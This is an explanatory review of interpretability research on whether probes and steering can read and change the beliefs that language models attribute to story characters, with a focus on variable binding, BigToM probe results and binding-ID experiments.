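# Does variable binding limit how reliably probes read agents' beliefs from a language model's activations?

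## What does it mean to read an agent's belief from activations, and why does binding matter?

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. As it processes a text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which researchers study to find out what information the model holds at each point. Their most common tool is the probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the text from the activations, such as whether a review is favourable. Some researchers have trained probes on a harder property, the beliefs of the people in a text, and report that a probe can recover what a character believes even when the character is wrong. A correct reading must identify both the belief and who holds it. Variable binding links a value to the thing it belongs to, here a belief to its holder.

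Suppose Anna believes a cup is blue, Ben believes it is red, and it is in fact green. If we swap the two beliefs, so that Anna believes the cup is red and Ben believes it is blue, the story still has the same words and the same concepts (two people, a cup, three colours), but the links between the people and the colours have changed. To predict which colour of cup Anna will look for, we need to know which colour is linked to her belief, and a list of the story's concepts doesn't include that.

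An agent here is anyone who can hold a belief: a character, the user of a chatbot, or the model itself. An attributed belief is what the model represents an agent as believing. Misbinding is an error in which the model has all the right values but assigns them to the wrong holders, as when it processes the original story and ends up with "Anna, red" and "Ben, blue".

### Tokens, layers and probes

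A model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer makes two additions to the vector at a token: attention brings in information from other tokens, and a component called the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms what is already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write this, leaving out a rescaling step, as

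h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h_ℓ is the vector after layer ℓ and h′_ℓ is the vector once attention has made its contribution. Since each layer adds to the vector and does not replace it, researchers call this running total the residual stream. In the usual kind of language model attention reaches only backwards. At the word "blue" in the original story, the residual stream can carry information about Anna but nothing yet about Ben, so a probe's result depends on the token and layer from which its input comes.

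A linear probe computes a score for each possible answer as a weighted sum of the activations h, using Wh + b, and picks the answer with the highest score. To build one for Anna's belief, a researcher might write a few thousand stories with varying colours, run them through the model, save the residual stream at one token and layer, and label each saved vector with the colour in Anna's belief. Training adjusts W and b until the scores fit the labels, leaving the model unchanged. The researcher then measures held-out accuracy, the share of correct answers on stories not used in training, and compares it with the chance level, the accuracy of guessing without the activations.

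A probe can score well above chance without any information about who believes what. Suppose the stories draw on ten equally common colours, so that random guessing scores 10 percent. A probe that detects only which three colours occur in a story can score 33 percent by guessing among them. If it also detects which colour is the true one and rules that out, it scores 50 percent. Swapped pairs of stories reveal the problem, because a probe with only this information gives the same answer for both stories in a pair and so is right about Anna at most half the time.

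More generally, a probe's accuracy is hard to interpret on its own. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, takes a hypothetical score of 87.8 and asks whether it is high or low. Probes can extract a lot of information even from networks with random weights, and a flexible probe may memorise its training examples. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) therefore trains the same kind of probe on words with random labels and subtracts its accuracy from the accuracy on the real task. The difference, called selectivity, was very low for small neural network probes with popular settings, but relatively high for linear probes and for bilinear ones, which multiply parts of two vectors together and so can test whether they match. Belinkov adds that control tasks suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to extend them to whole sentences. A belief with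 a holder is a property of at least a sentence, so control tasks would need adapting for belief probes.

### Decoding is not use

Even if a probe reads information perfectly, the model may not use that information. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) give the example of a small network that takes three digits i, j and k. Its three internal units hold i + j, i + j + k, and k. The network outputs the value of the second unit and ignores the other two. A probe can read i + j from the first unit without error, but that unit has no effect on the output.

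Trained networks show the same gap. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of patches, to count objects. The network gives its count from a special summary token. By the middle layers, linear probes could read the count from that token with more than 90 percent accuracy, but replacing the token with its counterpart from another image didn't change the network's answer until the last layers. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly from the patches that contained objects, but replacing those patches did change the answer. Counting objects is very different from tracking beliefs, so the result shows only that we can't presume a network uses the information a probe can read.

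Work on text also suggests that probes can detect properties a network doesn't use. In experiments on tense and grammatical number, *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found similar probe accuracy whether or not the network's task required the property. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke activations into separate features and intervened on them. Many of the features that carried weight in a probe reflected a behaviour but did not cause it.

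To test whether a model uses information in its activations, a researcher has to change the activations and observe how the output changes. The standard method is the interchange intervention, which copies part of the activations from one run of the model into another. Geiger and colleagues illustrate it with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network first adds x and y at some internal location and then adds z. The researcher runs the network on 4, 5 and 6, saves the vector at the suspected location, and inserts it there during a run on 1, 2 and 3, which would normally output 6. If the hypothesis is right, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. The test has to succeed across many pairs of inputs before it supports the hypothesis. Many papers call this operation activation patching, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes treating the two terms as synonyms.

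For the cup, the two runs would be the original story and its swapped twin. The researcher copies the part of the activations that supposedly holds Anna's belief from the swapped run into the original one, then asks the model about both people. The answer for Anna should change from blue to red, and the answer for Ben should stay red. If Ben's answer also changes to blue, the copied part held more than Anna's belief, perhaps the full record of which person goes with which color.

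Null results are harder to interpret. One alternative test removes the direction that a probe relies on from the activations and checks whether behaviour changes. Barez and colleagues point out that unchanged behaviour does not prove that the model doesn't use the information, because the model may hold a second copy or have another way to reach the same answer. Even a readout that the model doesn't use may be good enough for some purposes, such as monitoring, as long as it tracks the right thing. But because the model's answers don't depend on that readout, the two may stop matching when the stories change.

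### Whose belief is it?

Psychologists use the false-belief task to test whether children understand that others can be wrong. In its best-known version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. Anne moves the marble to a box. Sally comes back, and the child has to say where she will look. The correct answer is the basket, so a child who answers with the marble's actual location gets it wrong.

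Researchers give language models written versions of this task, but it has a weakness as a test of probes. Anne saw the move, so her belief matches the truth, and a probe that reads only the marble's actual location gets her belief right. In the cup story, both agents are wrong in different ways, so the two beliefs and the truth each correspond to a different colour.

The state of the world is green, because the story says so. The model's own belief is whatever it represents as true. This is normally green too, but it can differ if the model misreads the story or if the story contradicts what the model learned in training. The attributed beliefs are blue for Anna and red for Ben. A probe trained on stories in which these usually agree can learn to read any one of them, and we can't tell which from its accuracy on such stories.

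Researchers disagree about whether a language model has beliefs of its own. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that we should not expect a model trained on the writing of people who disagree to hold any belief as a whole; beliefs exist only for the individual agents it models in a given context. The paper's toy experiment uses an encyclopedia with three types of author. One type believes one set of propositions, another believes a different set, and the third believes everything in both. Andreas trained a small language model on 10,000 documents without any information about who wrote them. A linear probe on its activations then identified the author's type with 98 percent accuracy on held-out documents. The model also used this representation to generate text. When Andreas set its starting state to the average for the first type, it produced that type's propositions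 89 percent of the time. But every document had a single author, so the experiment did not test whether a probe can distinguish the beliefs of two people who disagree in the same text, which is when binding matters.

A first-order belief is about the world, as when Anna believes the cup is blue. A second-order belief is about another agent's belief, as when Ben believes that Anna believes the cup is blue. Representing the second-order belief requires binding the colour to Anna, and Anna's supposed belief as a whole to Ben. Swapping the names keeps the same words but describes Anna's belief about what Ben believes.

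### The binding problem

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, traced neural networks' trouble with structured objects, such as sentences, to "the elementary operation of binding a value to a variable". Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, define the binding problem as the inability of networks to dynamically and flexibly combine information that is spread throughout the network. In their example, a network has separate features for colour and shape. A red apple shown with a green pear activates the features for red, green, apple and pear, and so does a green apple shown with a red pear.

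Adding vectors together loses the information about which items belong together. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, note that the vectors for "cats", "chase" and "dogs" have the same sum whichever animal does the chasing. Similarly, Anna + blue + Ben + red is the same vector for both versions of the cup story. Tagging each item with its role does not solve the problem by itself. If Anna and Ben are both tagged "holder" and blue and red are both tagged "colour", the sum still has the same four terms after the swap. Smolensky gives an abstract example with two-letter strings coded by position: the pair ax and by has the same letters in the same positions as the pair ay and bx.

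The code therefore needs a term that depends on Anna and blue jointly. A network could have a separate vector for every possible pair, but McCoy and colleagues consider that unlikely in large models, since it would take an enormous stock of vectors. Smolensky's solution was the tensor product, which multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other. Let Anna be (1, 0) and Ben (0, 1), and let blue be (1, 0) and red (0, 1). With a row for each agent and a column for each colour, adding up the products for the two beliefs gives:

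| | Original story: blue | Original story: red | Swapped story: blue | Swapped story: red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two stories now have different codes. Multiplying a story's grid by Anna's vector picks out her row, which is the vector for blue in the original and red in the swapped version. This recovers the color vector exactly if no agent's vector is a weighted sum of the others.

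Trained models do bind, at least in many cases, although Greff and colleagues presented binding as something that the networks of their time could not do. McCoy and colleagues found that codes with tensor product structure closely approximate the internal representations of seven large language models, and that the models' behaviour changes little when such a code replaces the original representation. Because the text says who believes what, the links between agents and beliefs have to be in the activations, as Feng and Steinhardt (2023) observe in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, whereas facts learned in training can be stored in the model's weights. In principle, then, a probe has access to these links.

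### Two ways binding could limit a probe

The model may misbind the original story and link Anna to red. An excellent probe would then report red, which is correct about the model but wrong about the story, and no improvement to the probe would change that. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such an error in an earlier test, where a model that handles both images and text had to describe one cell in a grid of patterns. It answered "a triangle with an X inside", a mixture of two neighbouring cells. Splitting the grid into separate images made such errors much rarer.

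The other possibility is that the model binds correctly, but in a form the probe cannot read. The model then answers "blue" when asked about Anna, while on swapped pairs the probe does no better than guessing between the two colours. In experiments on vision transformers, Huang and colleagues found that the summary token held less than half of the information about which features belonged together. That information was mostly quadratic, so a readout has to multiply activations with each other as well as add them. The full set of image patches held nearly all of the information, and a probe with a simple form of attention could extract it. A linear probe on the summary token alone would have badly underestimated how much these networks bind. The networks processed images, so the figures are weak evidence about language models, but in language models too a linear probe can recover only some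 kinds of link.

Both problems can make the probe give the wrong colour for Anna, so the probe's accuracy alone cannot distinguish them. Comparing the probe with the model's own answers helps. If the model answers correctly and the probe does not, the link probably exists in some other form or at some other token. If both give Ben's colour for Anna, misbinding is the more likely explanation, though a model can also hold the right link and lose it before answering. Judging how far binding limits belief probes requires evidence on how often models attach a belief to the wrong agent and whether the links they get right are in a form that a probe can read.

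## What have probes for agents' beliefs found?

Linear probes can often detect whether a statement matches what the main character of a story believes, even when the character is wrong. Two studies measured this in detail using the same collection of short stories. None of the stories required the probes to distinguish between two people who are wrong in different ways, as Anna and Ben are about the cup, so we can't infer from high accuracy whether the model links a belief to its holder.

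### Belief probes on Mistral and DeepSeek

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) worked mainly with Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model. Their stories came from BigToM, which Gandhi and colleagues made in 2023 by having GPT-4 fill in templates. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker then swaps the oat milk for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version of the story but not in the other.

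The researchers added a statement about what the pitcher contains after each story, and gave each story-statement pair two labels. One records whether the statement is true for an all-knowing observer, whom they call the oracle. The other records whether it is true from the viewpoint of the protagonist, here Noor.

| Does Noor see the swap? | Statement | True for the observer? | True for Noor? |
|---|---|---|---|
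| Yes | The pitcher contains almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | The pitcher contains oat milk | No | No |
| No | The pitcher contains almond milk | Yes | No |
| No | The pitcher contains oat milk | No | Yes |

In each layer of the model, attention runs as a set of parallel units called heads, which carry different information between tokens. Zhu and colleagues saved the output x of every head at the last token of the statement. For each head they trained a logistic regression, p = σ(xW + b), where σ turns a score into a probability between 0 and 1. They also trained four-way probes, which had to get both labels right at once. These are the accuracies of the best head for each task, averaged over 100 random splits of the data:

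| Label | Accuracy (%) | Change seen (%) | Change unseen (%) | Chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observer | 97.8 | 97.7 | 97.8 | 50 |
| Protagonist | 78.3 | 80.7 | 76.2 | 50 |
| Both at once | 79.0 | 84.0 | 75.3 | 25 |

Probes could read the observer's label from many heads, in every part of the network except the first layers. For the protagonist's label, probes on most heads did no better than guessing, and the ten best heads were all in the same layer, about a third of the way up. Zhu and colleagues also report protagonist accuracies above 80 percent for some heads. The average over 100 splits is slightly lower than the reported figures, probably because the top score among so many heads on any one split is partly luck. Probes also read the observer's label better than the protagonist's in DeepSeek-7B-Chat. Small neural network probes, with one hidden layer of 256 units, did better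 overall than linear ones.

The probes also did better than the model's own answers. When Zhu and colleagues asked Mistral what the protagonist believes and offered two options, it was right on only 33 percent of the stories with an unseen change. The probe on the best protagonist head correctly labeled 76.2 percent of the statements after such stories. The two tasks have different formats, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that some information about the protagonist's viewpoint is present in the middle of the network and has little influence on the answer.

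### Steering along the probe directions

Zhu and colleagues tested whether the model uses this information by steering the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. While the model wrote its answer, they shifted each head's output along a probe's direction by a fixed multiple of the head's normal variation in that direction. The table gives the percentage of correct answers about the protagonist's belief. The last column counts a scenario only if the model answered both versions correctly.

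| Model | Direction of the push | Change seen | Change unseen | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | None | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Mistral | Random | 97 | 33 | 32 |
| Mistral | Towards "true for the protagonist" | 96 | 30 | 29 |
| Mistral | Away from "true for the observer" | 84 | 49 | 41 |
| Mistral | Towards "true for the protagonist, false for the observer" | 85 | 66 | 58 |
| DeepSeek | None | 73 | 47 | 37 |
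| DeepSeek | Random | 72 | 49 | 40 |
| DeepSeek | Towards "true for the protagonist, false for the observer" | 63 | 74 | 38 |

The direction from the protagonist probe, which ought to matter most, had almost no effect. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a stronger signal for the observer's view may have overpowered it. The direction from the four-way probe raised Mistral's score on the strictest measure from 31 to 58 percent.

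The same kind of push raised DeepSeek's accuracy on unseen changes by 27 points and lowered it on seen changes by 10. The share of scenarios in which DeepSeek got both versions right hardly changed, and a random push did slightly better on that measure. DeepSeek seems to have answered with the old state of the world more often, without getting better at distinguishing the two versions.

Zhu and colleagues then reused the four-way directions on two other tasks. In the first, the model predicts what the protagonist will do next. In the second, it must infer the protagonist's belief from an action, such as Noor reaching for the oat milk, without being told whether she saw the swap. Mistral's accuracy on false beliefs rose from 30 to 40 percent on the first task and from 22 to 38 percent on the second. Accuracy on both versions rose less, from 26 to 33 percent and from 16 to 22 percent. DeepSeek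 improved from 31 to 37 percent on the first task and fell from 29 to 28 percent on the second.

The directions also raised Mistral's false-belief accuracy from 63.8 to 71.0 percent on ToMi, an older set of stories in a different style. Scores on general language tests barely changed. The gain on the task without a "sees" or "does not see" sentence is the best sign that these directions involve more than that one phrase. However, Mistral's accuracy on true beliefs fell from 91 to 73 percent, so that gain is again partly a trade-off.

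### Model size, fine-tuning and wording

In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) probed 12 models with the BigToM stories to study how belief information depends on scale and training, which two models of the same size can't show. Six were Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, one of them fine-tuned to follow instructions. The other six were base and chat-tuned versions of Llama-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The researchers probed the residual stream at the last token in each layer, rather than individual attention heads.

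Probes could read the observer's label almost from the start of every network. Their accuracy quickly approached 100 percent in the larger models and reached 95 percent even in the smallest. The protagonist's label became readable only in the intermediate layers, where accuracy differed a lot between models. It reached about 80 percent in Llama-2-13B but only about 60 percent in Pythia-12B, which is similar in size. Bortoletto and colleagues attribute this difference to training, since Llama-2 was trained on nearly seven times as much text.

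Fine-tuning mattered most for the small models. At each model's best layer, the chat version of Llama-2 beat the base version by 20.0 points at 7 billion parameters, 11.2 at 13 billion and 5.0 at 70 billion. The largest chat model reached about 90 percent. Bortoletto and colleagues fitted a logarithmic curve to the base models and a straight line to the chat models, but each Llama-2 fit uses only three data points, so the evidence supports an upward trend with size much better than it supports a particular shape. Trott and colleagues, cited in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), found a similar trend in behaviour. Across 41 open models, sensitivity to what characters know grew with model size.

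Changes in wording affected the protagonist probes much more than the observer probes. Ten random tokens before the statement generally lowered the protagonist probes' accuracy, and so did the words "In the end", which Bortoletto and colleagues had expected to help. An irrelevant second statement, such as one about a water valve, lowered their accuracy in every model. Their accuracy rose when the story spelled out Noor's initial belief. Even the irrelevant statement lowered the observer probes' accuracy by only a few points.

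Bortoletto and colleagues conclude that representations of others' beliefs are brittle. Part of this brittleness may arise because the probes read the last token. When the second statement is added, that token belongs to the sentence about the valve, and the information about Noor may remain at an earlier token.

The protagonist probes scored below chance in the earliest layers. Bortoletto and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, and when they trained the probes for fewer than ten steps on one model, the probes scored at chance. They also found that Zhu and colleagues' code raises every below-chance accuracy to 50 percent.

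Overfitting could push a probe below chance because of how the stories are paired. Each scenario has a seen and an unseen version, and the protagonist's label for the same statement flips between them. If one version is in the training data and the other is in the test data, a probe that has memorised the scenario will get the test version wrong. The observer's label doesn't flip, so memorising the scenario would help a probe for the observer's beliefs. Neither group reports keeping both versions in the same split, so memorisation could explain some of the very high observer accuracy in early layers.

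### Steering without a probe

Bortoletto and colleagues also steered the models with a simpler method, contrastive activation addition, which needs no probe. For each story p they took a completion c⁺ with the desired answer and a completion c⁻ with the undesired one, and averaged the difference between the resulting activations a at layer l:

v_l = (1/N) Σ [a_l(p, c⁺) − a_l(p, c⁻)]

where N is the number of stories. They then added a multiple of v_l to the residual stream at every token after the prompt. For Llama-2-70B this takes 80 vectors, one per layer, while the method of Zhu and colleagues takes 5,120 probes.

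The improvements were often large. Llama-2-13B-chat's accuracy on both versions of the belief question rose from 47 to 91 percent, compared with 59 percent for steering along probe directions. Its accuracy at inferring beliefs from actions rose from 31 to 87 percent with vectors computed from the original task.

Bortoletto and colleagues interpret the vector as the direction for taking another agent's perspective. But the vector also raised this model's accuracy from 84 to 97 percent when the protagonist saw everything, a case where the model only needs to give the true state. A vector that generally pushed the model towards correct answers to this type of question would have the same effect.

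They ran a control in which the event in the story changes nothing relevant, such as a musician starting to play. But the published control scores are identical to the scores for seen changes in all 12 models, so they add little as a separate check. Results for the weakest models are also hard to interpret. Four of them scored exactly 44 percent on every measure before steering, and steering along probe directions moved several scores to exactly 54 percent. A model that always picks the same option letter could produce this pattern if steering changed which letter it picked.

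Even where steering clearly works, the vector is the same for every story, so it can't contain the link between Noor and oat milk, or between a farmer called Ravi and his mangoes. At most, it changes how the model uses links that it has made elsewhere.

### What the control tasks rule out

A probe on Llama-2-70B can have up to 16,385 adjustable numbers, enough to fit accidental patterns in a small dataset. Bortoletto and colleagues tested for this with a version of the random-label control tasks that Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019. In the original design, each word keeps the same random label throughout the training and test data. A probe can therefore score well on the control by memorising words, and if it does, it may have memorised them on the real task too.

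Bortoletto and colleagues instead shuffled the protagonist labels across their examples. Probes trained and tested on the shuffled data performed at chance, so the Llama-2 probes, which did well on the real labels, had high selectivity. The Pythia probes were too inaccurate on the real labels for the comparison to be very informative.

Shuffling the labels breaks every connection between a story and its label, so nothing a probe learns in training can help it on new examples. We would expect chance performance whether the original probe had read Noor's belief or relied on a cue that correlates with the real labels, so we can't use this control to determine which it did. The control can expose some faults in the set-up, such as one label being much more common than the other.

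In a second control, the researchers trained the probes on only the directions in which the activations vary most, keeping between 2 and 1,000 of them. The probes generally kept most of their accuracy with far fewer directions than the full activations have. This makes it less likely that they succeeded by memorising examples with thousands of weights, but they could still be using a shortcut that fits in a few directions.

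A probe could use such a shortcut for the observer's label by detecting whether the statement describes something going wrong. In each of these stories the world changes, so the statement that is true at the end always describes the new state. The change is usually a mishap, such as a monkey eating Ravi's mangoes, a cat crushing Juan's tomatoes or Aiko's flowers wilting. The probe could therefore get many labels right with no information about the story. Running the statements through the model without their stories would test this, but neither group reports doing so. The shortcut doesn't work for the protagonist's label, since the same statement is true for Noor in one version and false in the other.

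### Belief probes on newer models

Several 2026 papers train belief probes on newer models than Mistral-7B, Pythia and Llama-2, but in these papers "belief" means something the model itself holds or is about to conclude.

*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses probes that separate true statements from false ones. On held-out statements, the probes had a ROC-AUC of 0.966 with Llama-3.3-70B and 0.947 with the smaller Qwen3-14B. ROC-AUC is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance.

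*Reasoning Theater* (2026) uses probes to predict the final answers DeepSeek-R1 gives to multiple-choice questions after reasoning at length. A linear probe got 31.85 percent right, while a probe that could weigh information from many tokens got 87.98 percent. The second probe got only 28.24 percent when trained on random labels. Both BigToM studies probed a single token, so they too may have missed information spread across the text. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studies a model moving through a grid and its beliefs about its own position, whether it has a key and whether a door is open.

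High accuracy in such work doesn't carry over to attributed beliefs. On BigToM, the observer's label was nearly always much easier to read than the protagonist's, and newer models show a similar gap in their written output. *OmniToM* (2026) has models list the facts and beliefs in a story and scores the lists with F1, which combines the share of reference items a model finds with the share of its own items that are correct. Gemma-3 27B scored 81.08 on facts and 47.95 on characters' beliefs about the world, and Gemini-2.5 Pro scored 78.49 and 52.90. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) extended the protagonist and observer probes to LLaVA-Next-Video, a video model, again using labels for one protagonist and one observer, and found that many heads captured the protagonist's belief.

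### What the protagonist and observer labels test

Zhu and colleagues conclude from their probes that language models can distinguish different agents' beliefs. But a probe may separate the protagonist's perspective from the observer's without any information about who holds which belief.

Let s be 1 if Noor sees the swap and 0 if she doesn't, and let o be 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. By the table of labels, the statement matches Noor's belief exactly when s = o. A probe that detects only s scores 50 percent, because one of the two statements matches her belief in either version. A probe that detects only whether her belief differs from reality does no better, because in these stories that depends entirely on s. A probe that detects only o also scores 50 percent. To succeed, a probe has to use both s and o.

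A linear probe can't reliably tell whether s = o if the activations contain s and o only as separate directions. Its score, w₁s + w₂o + b, would have to be positive when s = o and negative otherwise. The two matching cases require b > 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b > 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. The other two require w₁ + b < 0 and w₂ + b < 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0. These sums contradict each other, so the probe gets at most three of the four cases right, or 75 percent.

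Zhu and colleagues tested their best heads against a baseline of 75 percent, which equals this ceiling. The best protagonist head scored 78.3 percent, only slightly higher. But a probe at the ceiling would score 100 percent on one version of the stories and 50 percent on the other, and this head scored about equally well on both. The largest Llama-2 chat model scored roughly 90 percent, well above the ceiling. These models seem to combine the two facts, so that their activations indicate whether a statement fits what the protagonist saw.

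The four-way probe needs less from the model's activations. Each of its four classes is a combination of the observer's and the protagonist's labels, and corresponds to one combination of s and o. A linear four-way classifier can therefore identify all of them from two separate directions, one for whether the statement is true and one for whether the protagonist saw the change. The probe could reach its 79.0 percent accuracy even if the model didn't represent the protagonist's belief.

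This also offers another explanation of the steering results. Steering was most effective towards "true for the protagonist, false for the observer", the class in which the protagonist did not see the change and the statement describes the old state. Steering in that direction could make the model treat the change as unseen, which would raise accuracy on unseen changes and lower it on seen ones, as happened in Mistral and DeepSeek.

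Even a probe that combines the two facts doesn't need the agent's name. It needs only a rule that gives the old state if the change was unseen and the new state if it was seen. The rule works the same way for Noor, Ravi or a camera that did or didn't record the event. At least one known signal in language models is this general. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, found attention heads that track whether a representation differs from the world, for outdated photographs as well as false beliefs.

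Some of the stories contain two people who disagree. When Noor misses the swap, her coworker knows about the almond milk. In an example from ToMi, Evelyn leaves the cellar and Owen then moves a belt from the bathtub to an envelope, so Evelyn should look for it in the bathtub and Owen in the envelope. But in each case the second person's belief is true, so it matches the observer's label, and neither study labels it separately.

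The statements are equally unspecific. In ToMi, the probe is given "Look for the belt in the bathtub", which doesn't say who is looking, and the BigToM statements that Zhu and colleagues show don't name anyone either. Bortoletto and colleagues give an example that begins "Noor believes", but they never compare it with a statement about the coworker's belief.

The stories have many different protagonists, but neither group reports testing on names that were absent from the probes' training data. Success on new names would not be evidence of binding anyway, because a probe that follows the nameless rule would also work for them.

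Researchers could test this directly by adding a customer to Noor's story who sees the swap that Noor misses. They would then ask about the statement "The milk pitcher contains oat milk" twice, once as Noor's belief and once as the customer's. Noor believes it and the customer doesn't, so a probe that detects only that someone missed the swap would give the same answer both times and score 50 percent, however accurate it is on BigToM.

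## How do language models bind names to attributes?

In short texts, language models mostly link a name to its attribute by adding matching labels to both. These labels depend more on the order in which the text mentions things than on the names. Most of the evidence comes from lists of simple facts, such as who lives where or which object is in which box. Nobody in these lists holds a false belief, but a probe for Anna's belief also has to pick up some link between "Anna" and "blue", and researchers have studied such links most closely in lists.

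### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt gave LLaMA-30B short texts about two people. In one, Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob in the capital city of Thailand, and the question is which city Bob lives in. To answer "Bangkok", the model must link Bob to Thailand. In this task, the people are the entities and the countries are their attributes.

Their hypothesis is that the model gives each pair a binding ID, which it adds to the activations at both words. For the first pair this gives

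Z(Alice) = f_E(Alice) + b_E(1)

Z(France) = f_A(France) + b_A(1)

where Z stands for the activations at a word, f for the part that depends on the word's content, and b for the binding ID. Bob and Thailand get b_E(2) and b_A(2). The two vectors in a pair don't have to be identical, as long as the model can recognise that they match. When the question mentions Bob, the model finds the attribute whose ID matches his and reads its content, Thailand. On this account, the activations at "Thailand" contain nothing about Bob except the ID of his pair.

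If this is right, the activations at "France" hold only the country and the first ID, a property that Feng and Steinhardt call factorizability. They tested this by replacing these activations with those at the first country, say "Japan", in another text. The model then favoured the new country's capital for Alice, and its answer for Bob stayed the same. When they replaced the activations for both the person and the country in the first pair, the model gave the new country's capital for the new person. When asked about Alice, it spread its probability about evenly over the possible answers.

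The hypothesis also predicts position independence, meaning that the model links a name to an attribute by matching their IDs, not by where they appear in the text. The models in this study handle position inside the attention step, so a researcher can change a vector's apparent position without altering the vector. Feng and Steinhardt gradually swapped the positions of the two people in this way, and the answers barely changed. Swapping the positions of the countries had a small effect, which seems to come from a general bias towards whichever country appears later. If the link had depended on position, the answers should have reversed.

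To manipulate the IDs directly, they subtracted the activations at the first country from those at the second and averaged the difference over 500 texts. The countries' content averages out, leaving an estimate of b_A(2) − b_A(1). Adding this vector at the first country and subtracting it at the second should swap the two countries' IDs. They did the same for the people. The table shows how often the model's answers still matched the original text, after a correction for the bias towards later attributes.

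| IDs exchanged | Correct for first person (%) | Correct for second person (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 100 |
| Countries | 0 | 3 |
| People | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 97 | 99 |

A model choosing at random between the two possible answers would score about 50 percent, so scores near zero mean that the model had linked each person to the other's country. Exchanging both sets of IDs restored the original links. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

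The model also used the exchanged links in further reasoning. In a harder task, it had to work out that Elizabeth lives in Paris and then use the statement that the person living in Paris likes tan. Exchanging either set of IDs cut LLaMA-65B's accuracy from 73–79 percent to 24–28 percent.

A belief about the cup links a person, an object and a colour. Feng and Steinhardt tried a three-part version with names, countries and hobbies, where Carol from Italy likes arts and Samuel from Italy likes swimming. Swapping IDs reduced accuracy from 100 percent to 3 percent or less. But one of the three terms stayed the same within each test, so the model only had to match the other two.

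Binding IDs seem to lie in a continuous space in which similar IDs are easy to confuse. In LLaMA-13B, Feng and Steinhardt erased the difference between two IDs and then added new IDs made by combining known ones. Accuracy was near 50 percent when the new IDs were close together and consistently high when they were far apart. This suggests that misbinding can arise when the model gives both pairs IDs that are too similar.

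The researchers found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model they tested from the LLaMA and Pythia families, but not in every task. In one exception, a fine-tuned model called Tulu-13B read a list that assigned the letters A and C to "Positive" and "Negative". The researchers replaced the activations at the end of the word "Negative" and the space after it with those from a list with the opposite assignment, which almost completely reversed the model's answers. If the model had been using binding IDs, this should have changed nothing, because the same word was in the same place in both lists. The model must have stored the letter and the word together in those activations.

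### The label mostly records order

A binding ID has to differ between pairs, and the simplest way to tell pairs apart is to number them. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) presents evidence that models do something like this. Its test texts place seven objects in seven boxes, beginning with coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H, and the model must complete a sentence about what one box contains.

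Dai and colleagues collected the activations at the box's letter in that final sentence and used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, the activations lined up along one direction in the order the boxes first appeared in the text, whatever their letters. They call this code the ordering ID.

They then shifted the activations for Box Z along this direction in equal steps. The objects in this text were, in order, coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat. After one step, the model's output placed the stone in Box Z. Steps two to six gave the map, the map again, the string, the watch and the meat. The model repeated the map and skipped the coat because each place in the order covers a range of values along the direction, so a fixed step can stay within one range or jump over the next.

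Dai and colleagues tested whether the direction encoded order or just the number of tokens before the box. They put filler text of varying length in front of the list, which moves every box without changing the order. The activations' position along the direction correlated strongly with order and hardly at all with the length of the filler. This fits the position independence that Feng and Steinhardt found, since if the activations at a name already encode "second", moving them elsewhere won't change that.

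In another control, Dai and colleagues rewrote the texts to mention the same objects and boxes without placing any object in a box, as in "the bell and Box F are scattered around". The ordering IDs of the objects and boxes still matched almost as closely as before. A probe that compares ordering IDs could therefore indicate that the bell is in Box F even though the text doesn't place it there.

According to *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026), order also governs how a model handles the name in a question. Zhou's simplest texts state two facts, such as that Alice eats an apple and Bob eats a pear. He recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, once with a question about Alice and once with a question about Bob, and took the difference between the two. He then averaged this difference over many texts with other names and called the result the ordinal vector.

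Swapping the order of the two facts tests whether this vector represents "from Alice to Bob", in which case it would stay the same, or "from the first fact to the second", in which case it would reverse. It reversed in Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, with cosines between −0.82 and −0.93 (−1 means exactly opposite directions). For new pairs of names in the original order, the change between the two questions had an average cosine of about 0.9 with the vector.

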